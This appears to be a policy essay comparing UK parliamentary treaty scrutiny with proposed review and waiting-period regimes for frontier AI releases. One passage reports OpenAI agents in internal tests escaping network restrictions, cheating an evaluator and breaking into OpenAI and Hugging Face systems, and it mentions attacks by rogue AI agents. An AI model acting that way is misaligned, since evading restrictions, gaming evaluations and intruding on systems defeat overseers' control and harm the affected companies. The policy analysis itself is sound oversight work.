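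The House of Commons can repeatedly delay a treaty but has nobody who regularly reads treaties, while the Lords, which has a specialist committee, can only make ministers explain themselves. CITP, a trade policy research centre, proposes a Commons sifting committee that would work with the Lords committee to pick out the treaties that need thorough examination.

### The argument over more time

The Lords committee has to find and question witnesses before it can report on an important treaty. Lord Anderson, a member, pointed out that suitable experts may be busy or live abroad. For the Chagos agreement, the committee had just over three weeks to report before the scheduled debate, and Fox said it could not get witnesses in that time. Committees in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments may also want to comment on a treaty that affects their work, and they have the same 21 sitting days to do so.

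The House of Lords International Agreements Committee asked for more time to review the Chagos agreement several months before the two governments signed it, and ministers refused. At a hearing published as the committee's *Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025), Foreign Office minister Catherine West said that 21 sitting days were enough in most cases. Her officials had found that comparable countries allowed about 15 to 20 days, and Canada 21. Hannay replied that Australia and Canada had copied the British period, which made the comparison circular.

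West thought ministers would grant any reasonable request, but she would not list the factors they would consider. The Foreign Office's legal director told the committee that the government had given its reasons for refusing the Chagos request, but Goldsmith did not believe it had given any.

In a September 2025 report, the House of Lords International Agreements Committee found the statutory period too short for a significant treaty. It asked for a single extension, which Hannay pressed for again in March 2026. It also wanted ministers to publish the factors they weigh, so that Parliament could tell practical objections from political ones. It recommended that, in the longer term, significant treaties should need Parliament's consent.

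The government replied on 3 December. It offered to improve working practices but saw no strong case for fundamental reform, according to quotations members read out in the March debate, transcribed by Westminster Brief. Goldsmith complained that the reply did not directly address the request for a single extension. Ministers said they needed the freedom to refuse, but would not describe the circumstances in which they might use it. Anderson compared the reply to a spoof model answer to any parliamentary committee, circulated among diplomats in about 1961, which offered many thanks but no commitments.

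The government's main defence was that the 2010 Act strikes a careful balance between ministers and Parliament. Lord Kerr, a former diplomat, gave the best answer, arguing that if the balance was right in 2010, it must be wrong now that Britain has left the EU. When Parliament passed the Act, the EU negotiated trade agreements on Britain's behalf. British members of the European Parliament had a right to information throughout those negotiations and a vote on the result, and committees at Westminster could question ministers before those ministers voted in Brussels. Britain lost all of these checks when it left.

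Baroness Chapman, replying for the government, said that ministers sometimes have to meet deadlines agreed with the other country. She also mentioned that the government had extended the review period for the hundred-year partnership with Ukraine to allow a debate. She promised better warning of forthcoming treaties and a new template for explanatory memoranda, and said that once treaties were signed, the government would normally share the text of those likely to interest the committee.

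In a letter of 11 May, Chapman (2026) again rejected any presumption in favour of an extra 21 sitting days. The committee must justify each request, but ministers will give it "appropriate weight" and explain any refusal. This is a modest gain after the dispute over Chagos. Ministers still decide, but the committee will have a written reason to publish and criticise.

### A joint committee in Australia

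Australia's Parliament has had a Joint Standing Committee on Treaties, with members from both houses, since 1996. The government normally presents a treaty to Parliament 15 or 20 sitting days before binding the country to it, with a "national interest analysis" that gives the reasons for joining and the likely costs and effects. The committee reviews the treaty, can take evidence from the public and reports to both houses, but its recommendations do not bind the government.

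Australia therefore gives Parliament no more time than Britain does, as Chapman pointed out. But in Australia members of both houses sit on one committee, so the lower house, which decides who governs, takes part in the detailed work. Lord Callanan, speaking for the Conservative opposition in March, opposed fundamental reform in Britain but found the national interest analysis convincing.

For AI, the comparison suggests deciding who the reviewer will be before setting the number of days, because a thirty-day review period is of little use if nobody with the right skills is free to start on the first day.

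### Four possible reviewers of a frontier model

A legislature has the best claim to object on the public's behalf, but its members could not test a model themselves and would depend on whoever did. In the March debate, Baroness Lawlor complained that officials draft the questions for treaty inquiries and take the lead in choosing witnesses, and that the search for consensus hides political disagreement. Something similar could happen with AI if members treated a test report as the whole decision. Testers can measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but whether the benefits of release justify that risk is a political question.

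A regulator could have permanent technical staff and legal power over companies. Banking is the usual precedent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strength of bank supervision to three things: the bank cannot stop the supervisor's pay, everyone knows how a warning can become an order, and the supervisor can act as well as report, for example by freezing a product. The paper also gives examples of failure. The Swiss regulator used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

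Private auditors can be easier to hire and may know the technology better than officials. The usual worry is that they depend on the company they examine. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Enron, which paid its auditor Arthur Andersen millions before both firms collapsed. They suggest that all participating developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own examiners.

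In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. This would solve much of the problem of getting information. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, no developer has yet described anyone outside the company who could stop a release.

Government testing bodies are the closest to ready, since Britain and the United States already have one each. Both examine models and report on them, but neither is a regulator, so someone else has to decide what to do about the results.

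Testers or auditors could produce the evidence, a regulator could decide whether to object, and a legislative committee could examine how both did their work. It would also be sensible to start by sorting models into two groups, as the Lords committee does with treaties. A reviewer could then clear a minor variant of a known model within days and keep most of its staff for the one in six that might be dangerous.

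### Two government testers

The American body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year and calls it "tiny". That is about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, which would be around $80 million.

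If each body spent its whole budget on 12 evaluations a year, CAISI would have about $830,000 for each one and the British institute about $6.7 million. The comparison is rough because both have other work to do, but the testing body in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has a much smaller budget.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

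On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

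On 8 November, ABC News carried a report, citing two anonymous former government officials, that CAISSI staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

A tester with the president's support might get faster access to models and more attention for its warnings. But the White House decides, case by case, how to treat particular developers, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June. If the same people supervise the tests, outsiders cannot tell whether a favourable result reflects the model or the company's standing with the administration. An informal reporting line makes this worse, because nobody can look up who is entitled to instruct the staff.

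Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. CAISSI does badly on this check, since its director lasted only days in April. The British institute is better funded, but it is also part of a government department, and a minister could cut its budget. Its access to models depends on voluntary agreements that a developer could decline to renew.

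Publication would help in both countries. The Lords committee is not independent of politics either, since its members belong to parties, but it publishes its evidence and conclusions, so readers can judge its work. A testing body that kept dangerous details secret could still publish the dates it received each model and finished testing it, and whether it had asked for more time.

### Time to build and time to check

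Those dates would also show how many weeks of work each model receives, which is missing from the debate about waiting periods. Lawmakers need that information to choose a sensible number of days, and a budget does not provide it. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 and the 30 days that Americans for Responsible Innovation would give federal evaluators are both round numbers, like Ponsonby's 21 days.

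Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that every developer publish two durations for each new model generation. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined before starting. The review covers what the model can now do, what people should no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

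They chose the word "check" over "understand" because a check can be finished. People might never fully understand a frontier model, so a rule that made developers wait for understanding could hold them up forever. A team can finish a fixed list of tests, although it can still reach the wrong conclusion.

The proposal sets no correct ratio between the two durations. A short check might be better than a long one, and checking need not always be quicker than building. The numbers are meant to reveal "review debt", the proposal's term for what builds up when a developer trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly dealt with the open questions about the previous one.

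Suppose one team reviews a developer's models, each review takes 45 days, and a new model arrives every 30 days. After 180 days, the developer has submitted six models and the team has finished reviewing four. The fifth and sixth are still waiting when the seventh arrives. A longer waiting period would delay the releases but wouldn't speed up the reviews. A second team would clear the backlog but would double the staff needed.

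The developer would also publish, in advance, a rule on what must be complete before its next major step, such as certain tests or the review of a serious incident. Under the proposal, a developer can publish the durations and the rule immediately and on its own. The rule would become binding later, through a contract among developers and eventually a law, because a company that bound only itself could fall behind its rivals.

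Developers would have an incentive to manipulate the figures. A company could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it finished early. Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would therefore keep both clocks, with the original logs, and record the building time in stages. Until there is one, the company would keep the clocks itself and have to disclose this.

An incident at OpenAI gives some evidence of how long it can take to recognise a problem. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but even with full access, nobody at the company understood its wider significance until an audit in July, about two months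 later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating this figure as typical, and it did not come from a planned review. A team looking for this behaviour might have found it sooner. Even so, a 30-day review that began with the first signs in May could have ended before anyone realised what they meant. A reviewer would need the power to reopen a case when new evidence appeared.

### What waiting costs

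A few weeks' delay usually does the parties to a treaty little harm. Neither side gets the benefits until the treaty takes effect, so neither normally gains an advantage from the wait itself. India, for example, gained no advantage over Britain while Parliament considered their trade agreement. Delay can do harm in an emergency, or if another country concludes a better deal first.

A rival AI developer may gain a good deal from a delay, because it can release its own model and sign up customers while another company waits. Leading developers now release models so close together that a wait of ordinary length could change their order. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. In June 2026, the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 were between two and three weeks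 apart.

The table applies several waiting periods to Gemini 3 Pro, assuming Google submitted the model for review on its actual release date. Because 21 sitting days can span different numbers of calendar days, the table includes both the 43 days they took for the India agreement and the 100 they took for Gibraltar. The last column instead assumes that the review began at the same time as Google's own final testing, with 25 days of testing chosen only for illustration.

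| Waiting period | New release date if only Google had to wait | Rival models already out | Delay if the review overlapped with 25 days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | None |
| 30 days | 18 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | 5 days |
| 21 sitting days, as for India (43 days) | 31 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | 18 days |
| 90 days | 16 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | 65 days |
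| 21 sitting days, as for Gibraltar (100 days) | 26 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | 75 days |

AI companies say they cannot slow down alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. But Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that a company that paused while the others continued could lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer.

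Investors add to the pressure. The same paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone agreed to computing contracts worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A developer can use its chips for other work during a review, but it has to wait longer for income from the new model.

### A wait for everyone, or one that overlaps with testing

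The competition argument is strongest against a voluntary wait, which would put the most cautious company behind its rivals, and much weaker against a law that applies to every developer. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all faced a 30-day wait in late 2025, their models would have come out on 18 December, 24 December and 10 January. Each company would have started earning money from its new model 30 days later, but the order of the releases and the gaps between them would have been the same.

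The same delay could hurt a smaller company more than a large one, because the large company can live on income from its existing products while the smaller one may be close to running out of money. The rule would also have to give every developer the same service. If a small testing body took models one at a time, the second company in the queue might wait 60 days because the first had submitted its model a day earlier. Public submission dates would let companies check that officials were not favouring anyone.

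Running the review alongside the developer's own tests shortens the delay further. The developer has to test the model, prepare its safeguards and write its documents anyway, so the review delays release only by the days it continues after that work ends. If the review starts 25 days before then, a 30-day review adds five days and a 14-day review adds none, but a 90-day review still adds 65.

A reviewer who starts early gets an unfinished model, and some results may no longer apply if the developer changes it on the twentieth day. The reviewer could repeat the affected tests, and the law could extend the review by a few days after a major change, which would give the developer a reason to submit something close to the final version.

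Developers could also give selected partners limited access during the review. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days with selected partners before its wide launch in July 2026, so a 14-day review that began with the limited launch would have delayed the wide one by only two days. Security teams could start using the new model to repair software flaws, which matters because delaying a useful model harms the public as well as its developer. However, the partners would be using a model whose review was incomplete, so limited access suits a small group with good security better than a large list of paying customers.

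### Competition between countries

A national law cannot make foreign developers wait in their own countries. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only so much because they feel they must keep their lead over China, and he thought stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have accepted checks before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But that took a treaty between the two governments, so the example supports negotiating one and does not remove the disadvantage of waiting in the meantime.

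A country can require foreign companies to follow the same rule when they sell to its residents. This would protect its own developers at home but not in other markets, and it would do little about open weights that people can download from abroad.

How much a country would lose also depends on which step has to wait. If the wait applies only to public release, the developer can keep training its next model and using the current one for research. It would lose some sales, but the country's technical lead would barely change. A wait before internal deployment could shrink that lead more, because developers increasingly use AI to build AI, and 30 days without the newest model could slow work on its successor.

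The case for review is also stronger there, because the OpenAI agents broke out of internal tests and reached another company's systems without any public release. One compromise would let a small group of staff use the new model in a secure environment during the review, with detailed logs, as the unpublished White House framework reportedly does. The company's researchers could continue some of their work without giving the model access to all of the company's systems.

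## What an objection can do, and when the wait can be skipped

The 2010 Act treats silence as consent, so opponents of a treaty have to secure and win a vote within the 21 sitting days, while supporters don't have to do anything.

Most countries put that burden on the government instead. *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, a PoliticsHome article by committee chairs Emily Thornberry and Lord Goldsmith, cites evidence that 148 countries constitutionally require parliament to approve some or all treaties.

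### The record since 2010

The House of Commons has never objected to a treaty under the Act, so MPs have never used their power to delay one repeatedly. The Commons does not seem to have voted on an objection either, since UK Parliament's page for failed attempts, *Motion that the treaty should not be ratified rejected*, has no entries. Governments usually have a majority, and they control most of the timetable. Thornberry and Goldsmith list several agreements for which ministers refused time for a debate, including the Chagos agreement and the trade agreements with Australia and New Zealand.

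The House of Lords has objected once. On 22 January 2024 it voted by 214 to 171 that ministers should not ratify the asylum treaty with Rwanda until further guarantees were in place. The Lords asked for this delay because the treaty promised protections for asylum seekers that Rwanda had not yet put into practice.

An objection from the Lords alone does not start a second waiting period, so ministers only had to explain why they still wanted to ratify the treaty with Rwanda. They continued with a bill that required courts and officials to treat Rwanda as a safe country. Parliament passed it in April, and Britain ratified the treaty, unchanged, the same month. Labour dropped the scheme after winning the general election in July.

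A Conservative motion against ratifying the Chagos treaty failed in the Lords in June 2025, by 205 votes to 185. Had it passed, ministers could have overridden the unelected House. The elected Commons could have imposed a second wait by objecting, but it never got the chance to vote on a motion.

### Whether the threat of a vote is enough

Supporters of the procedure can reply that the number of objections is a poor measure of its effect, because ministers may leave out terms that Parliament would reject. This is hard to test, because negotiating drafts are usually secret and nobody can count the clauses that ministers decided not to ask for.

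However, the argument requires ministers to see an objection as a real risk, and there is little sign that they do. They did not renegotiate the Rwanda treaty after the Lords' vote. In the Commons, they can usually prevent a vote by not scheduling time for one.

Votes that ministers cannot avoid have had more effect. A 2018 Act barred the government from ratifying the Brexit withdrawal agreement until the Commons had approved it. MPs rejected Theresa May's deal three times in early 2019, and Boris Johnson's government then negotiated different terms for the Irish border. The case was unusual because neither prime minister had a reliable majority at the time, but it shows that a parliamentary vote can change a treaty when the government has to win it.

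In January 2020 MPs considered an amendment that would have put a similar requirement into law for the next agreement with the EU. Ministers would have had to win a Commons vote, give committees time to report and wait at least 14 days after laying the treaty. Robin Walker, the minister responding, said that such requirements would "risk impeding and delaying negotiations". MPs rejected the amendment by 347 votes to 251. Walker assumed that a compulsory vote would affect the talks, but he apparently had no such worry about the 2010 Act, which would apply anyway.

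AI developers would probably respond to incentives in the same way. A company has a reason to fix problems before submitting a model if it thinks the reviewer might object and that an objection would have consequences. A reviewer that had never objected in 16 years would give it little reason to do so.

### Two ways to skip the wait

Section 22 of the 2010 Act lets a minister ratify a treaty without the usual steps if the minister believes the case is exceptional. The minister must still give Parliament the text and a statement of reasons, either beforehand or as soon as practicable afterwards. The Act does not define an exceptional case, and nobody outside the government has to agree that one exists. Ministers cannot use the exception after either House has voted against the treaty.

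Ministers used this power in July 2022 to ratify the agreements admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO. Both countries had applied after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the alliance's promise of mutual defence would not cover them until every member had ratified. NATO's members signed the agreements on 5 July, and Britain ratified within the week. The usual wait of 21 sitting days would have run into the autumn because the summer recess was close.

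Waiting would not have delayed either country's entry, because Turkey and Hungary took far longer than Britain to ratify. Finland joined only in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Ministers could not have known this in July 2022, and quick ratification also showed support for two countries that Russia might threaten. The agreements were short and had wide support in Parliament, so a longer review would have found little.

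The trade agreement with the EU in December 2020 was a much harder case. Negotiators finished it on 24 December, a week before Britain's transitional arrangements with the EU ran out. Both Houses returned on 30 December and in a single day passed the bill to put the 1,246-page treaty into British law. *Parliament’s role in scrutinising the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2020), an article published by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, called the process a farce. It compared the timetable with that for the Single European Act, the treaty that created the EU's single market. The Commons debated the bill for that treaty on five days over three months, and finished a year before the treaty was due to take effect.

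Ministers would have had to lay the agreement by mid-November to fit in 21 sitting days before the end of the year, but they were still negotiating it then. They could have declared an exceptional case under section 22. Instead, they put a clause in the bill that removed the waiting period for this agreement and two related ones. Parliament therefore waived the 21 days itself by passing the bill, whereas a minister made that decision in 2022.

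The difference was mostly a formality, because MPs who voted against the bill would have risked leaving Britain with no agreement two days later. The European Parliament insisted on more time. Both sides applied the agreement provisionally from 1 January, and its members approved it in late April. The Hansard Society's article suggested that Westminster might use the same period for more scrutiny before Britain ratified, but after 30 December the law no longer required ministers to wait.

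A war created the urgency in 2022, but in 2020 both governments had known the deadline for almost a year and were partly responsible for finishing late. An AI developer could put a reviewer under the same kind of pressure as in 2020 by announcing a launch date or promising a model to customers before the review ends.

### Why a company cannot hold the override

Ministers who ratify a treaty after an objection have to publish their reasons, answer questions in Parliament and keep the support of a Commons majority. Their power to override an objection is tolerable because others can hold them responsible for using it.

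Suppose an AI law copied this rule exactly, with the developer in the minister's place. If a regulator objected to a new model, the company could publish a statement explaining why it disagreed and release the model the next morning. The rule would require nothing more of the company, and its executives, unlike a minister, do not answer to a legislature that can vote them out of office.

If an AI law has an override, someone else should hold it. A senior minister is the obvious candidate, and British merger law offers a precedent. In 2008 the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, found that Lloyds TSB's takeover of HBOS, a bank close to collapse, could seriously reduce competition. The business secretary, Peter Mandelson, allowed it to protect the financial system. People argued about that decision for years, but they knew who had made it and on what grounds.

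The same arrangement would let a regulator concentrate on safety and leave any wider reasons for release, such as national defence, to a minister. It would also risk favouritism, which is a reason to make the minister publish the decision and to let a court review it.

### Release when time runs out

An objection can be overridden only if the reviewer makes one, so a more basic question is what happens if the reviewer does nothing, either because it is satisfied or because it has not finished.

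Merger review in the United States is a well-tested example. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days. They can then complete the deal if the agencies do nothing, but if the agencies demand more information, the companies must supply it and then normally wait another 30 days. An agency that wants to stop the deal generally has to persuade a federal judge.

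This default favours the companies, as the 2010 Act favours ministers. But here, unlike under the Act, the reviewer can extend the wait, and a company that is slow to hand over documents delays only its own training or release.

OpenAI proposed a weaker version for AI in its blueprint for federal law, published on 2 June 2026. Fatima Faisal Khan annotated the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology that same month. CAISI would be able to test a model but not block it, and the developer could go ahead if a deadline was missed. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

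Khan accepts that this avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, but doubts the remaining checks could cope with a catastrophe. Publishing CAISI's warning would not prevent the release, and holding the company liable would not undo the harm. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would bring the scheme closer to merger review.

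Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The two companies, both of which such a law would cover, therefore disagree about whether the reviewer should be able to stop them.

### Release only on approval

Under the opposite default, a model stays off the market until the reviewer has acted on it. ControlAI's licensing proposal works this way, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes close. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for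 testing before offering them on the market. Having to submit a model for testing does not necessarily mean it has to pass, but a developer would gain nothing by waiting for a deadline to expire.

The choice between these two defaults matters most when the reviewer is overloaded. Suppose the law sets a limit of 60 days, and the team from the earlier example needs 45 days for each review while a new model arrives every 30 days. The team reviews the models in order and finishes every review, even if the developer has already released the model.

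| Model | Submitted | Review finished | Release if time can run out | Release only on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Second | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Third | Day 60 | Day 135 | Day 120, with 15 days of testing left | Day 135 |
| Fourth | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 150, with 30 days of testing left | Day 180 |
| Fifth | Day 120 | Day 225 | Day 180, before testing starts | Day 225 |

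Under automatic release, the public gets the fifth model before anyone has tested it. If approval is required, its developer waits 105 days for a 45-day review, and later developers wait longer. Companies therefore have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger testing budget when approval is required, and a reason to prefer a small one when release is automatic.

An approval requirement also lets officials stop a developer without giving reasons, by never deciding. A law could reduce this danger by letting the developer ask a court to order a decision after a certain date.

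### Release unless a court forbids it

A third design allows release by default but lets the government seek to stop it, with a judge involved. A Senate draft under discussion in September 2026 seems to follow this design, although nobody has published the text. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

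Accounts of the court's role differ slightly. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, writes that the draft would involve federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a government power to block, which the company could then challenge in court. The developer may be able to release the model while the judge considers the case if the government has to sue first, but if the company has to sue, the model stays off the market until the ruling, and even a weak objection could delay it by months. A good law would specify who has to go to court and whether the model can be released before the judge decides.

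Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials in named posts could order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model, or to withdraw one already in service. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during an accelerated case, but would lapse if the court took longer than a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent.

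The government can act quickly, the developer gets an early hearing, and neither can win just by stalling. But the standard of evidence may be too high for some dangers. Officials might have good reason to think that a model could help someone make a biological weapon but be unable to show that anyone was about to try. For such cases the blueprint relies on its ordinary rules. Each developer would have to set out in advance the conditions under which it would stop, and development or deployment would halt during any dispute about whether a safeguard was adequate.

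The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also includes an emergency power. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's activities to address an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to justify the order, a court could review it, and Congress would receive reports. Each ordinary violation would instead carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

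A court is harder to pressure than an official the president can dismiss, and it has to give reasons. But judges know little about frontier models and would depend on the two sides' experts. A right to go to court is also of little use to a government that has not seen the model, so this design still needs compulsory notice and testing beforehand.

### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

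| Proposal | If the reviewer does nothing | Who could stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | Release goes ahead at the deadline | Nobody outside the company | Company proposal |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developer must complete testing before marketing the model | Energy Department, at least until testing | In the Senate; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Senate draft | Release apparently goes ahead | Government, with a role for federal courts | No published text; talks stalled in September |
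| FRONTIER Act | Release goes ahead | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | In House committees since July |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint | Release goes ahead | Named officials for 72 hours, then a court | Advocacy group's proposal |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill since it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September, citing recent attacks by rogue AI agents, but *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the speaker of the House did not plan to act on AI before the November elections. Cruz said at the end of September that he and Klobuchar still had no agreement, so the committee could not take up their bill until after the elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes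 him as "frustrated by that".

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that the elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, may become its chair. In October she published six principles, including continuous testing by the government and outside groups. The principles leave open how to enforce the rules, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), so they do not yet amount to a choice between the three defaults. President Trump, who could veto any bill, dismissed the case for strong federal regulation in September.

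### Why Congress cannot object as the Commons can

Under the 2010 Act, one House can delay ratification by passing a resolution. The US Constitution would not allow Congress to give one of its chambers a similar power over AI models.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let either house of Congress cancel immigration officials' decision to suspend a deportation. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. Officials lawfully suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives voted to cancel the suspension. The Court held that a vote that changes the legal rights of people outside Congress is lawmaking, so both houses must pass it and present it to the president to sign or veto.

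A Senate resolution against releasing a model would have the same defect, and so would a committee's vote. Congress could pass a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. In 2019, for example, both houses passed three resolutions to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress a right to review exports of advanced AI chips to China, similar to its right to review large arms sales.

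Ponsonby's original practice would be easier to copy. In *Chadha* the Court distinguished the power it was striking down from "report and wait" laws, which require an official to report a decision to Congress and wait before carrying it out. Congress can use the time to hold hearings or pass an ordinary law. It could also require AI developers to report their decisions and wait. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946, and the new committee could receive the developers' reports and question the companies. An objection with legal force would have to come from an agency or a court.

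### Whether publishing a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that block speech or publication in advance. If releasing a model is speech, making a developer wait for permission might be a prior restraint.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restrictions on dangerous models, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers use to train a model, because people write and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect the model's weights, because these are instructions for a machine and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas.

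They base this distinction partly on a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government said he needed an export licence to publish it. A district court agreed with Bernstein that the program's source code, the version programmers read and write, was speech. On appeal, the judges did not extend that reasoning to object code, the version that only a computer uses. The case ended without a binding precedent, so the question remains open.

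Someone challenging an AI law could answer that a language model's function cannot be separated from its expression, because its whole purpose is to produce language. Mark and Scher also accept that people who write something with a model probably have a right to publish it. A test of whether a model refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon is, on its face, a test of what the model writes.

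Whether the government can block publication depends largely on which standard a court applies. The strictest standard requires proof that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to face the strictest standard, and thought in 2025 that the government would struggle to meet it because AI had not yet caused destruction on that scale.

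They are more optimistic about a licensing system for models. Even if a court treated it as a restraint on speech, the system could survive with four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a model;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The government might not have to wait for a disaster before acting. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful negotiation to designated terrorist groups, without requiring evidence that those groups were about to attack the United States.

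A law that let officials keep a model off the market by saying nothing would fail the safeguard requiring a prompt decision, and might fail the others too. The 72-hour order followed by a court case fits these safeguards much better. Release when time runs out is the easiest of the three defaults to defend in court, since the government forbids nothing, but for the same reason it protects the public least.

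### What an emergency exception would need

An AI law would need to provide for two kinds of emergency. Officials may have to stop a model faster than the normal procedure allows, or a developer may have to release one before the review is over.

The 72-hour rule is a good starting point for orders that stop a model. It would have required the Commerce Department to go to court within three days of restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026, or let the restrictions lapse. The law should also let the government show classified evidence to the judge in private, since officials might otherwise hold back the facts that justified the order.

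As it stands, section 22 is less suitable for early release, because the person who wants to skip the wait also decides whether the case is exceptional. A developer almost always has a commercial reason to think its case is urgent. An official outside the company should decide, and should be able to name a specific harm that the wait would cause. For example, the new model might fix a serious fault in a version that millions of people already use, or it could help defenders repair a software flaw that attackers are exploiting. Missing a launch date the company set for itself would not count as such a harm.

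The permission should cover only what the emergency requires. If hospitals need a model to repair their systems, the developer can supply it only to the people doing that work while the ordinary review continues. Permission to publish the model's parameters would be much harder to justify, because nobody could withdraw them if the review later found a problem.

Two of section 22's rules are worth keeping. The official should have to send the legislature a statement of reasons promptly, even if part of it must stay confidential. And nobody should be able to use the exception after the reviewer has objected, because a developer that had just lost the argument about safety could otherwise try again by calling the release urgent.

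The official also has to be available at weekends and during holidays, because software flaws come to light then too. An office with someone on duty at all hours could answer a request within a day. If no one were on duty, a developer facing a real emergency would have to choose between breaking the law and leaving people exposed to harm.

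## When the commitment takes effect

A waiting period is useful only if the decision is still open when it ends, as it usually is with treaties. Until ministers ratify a trade agreement, for example, tariffs normally stay where they were and the country can still decline to join. Parliament therefore loses little if it waits until the twentieth sitting day to object.

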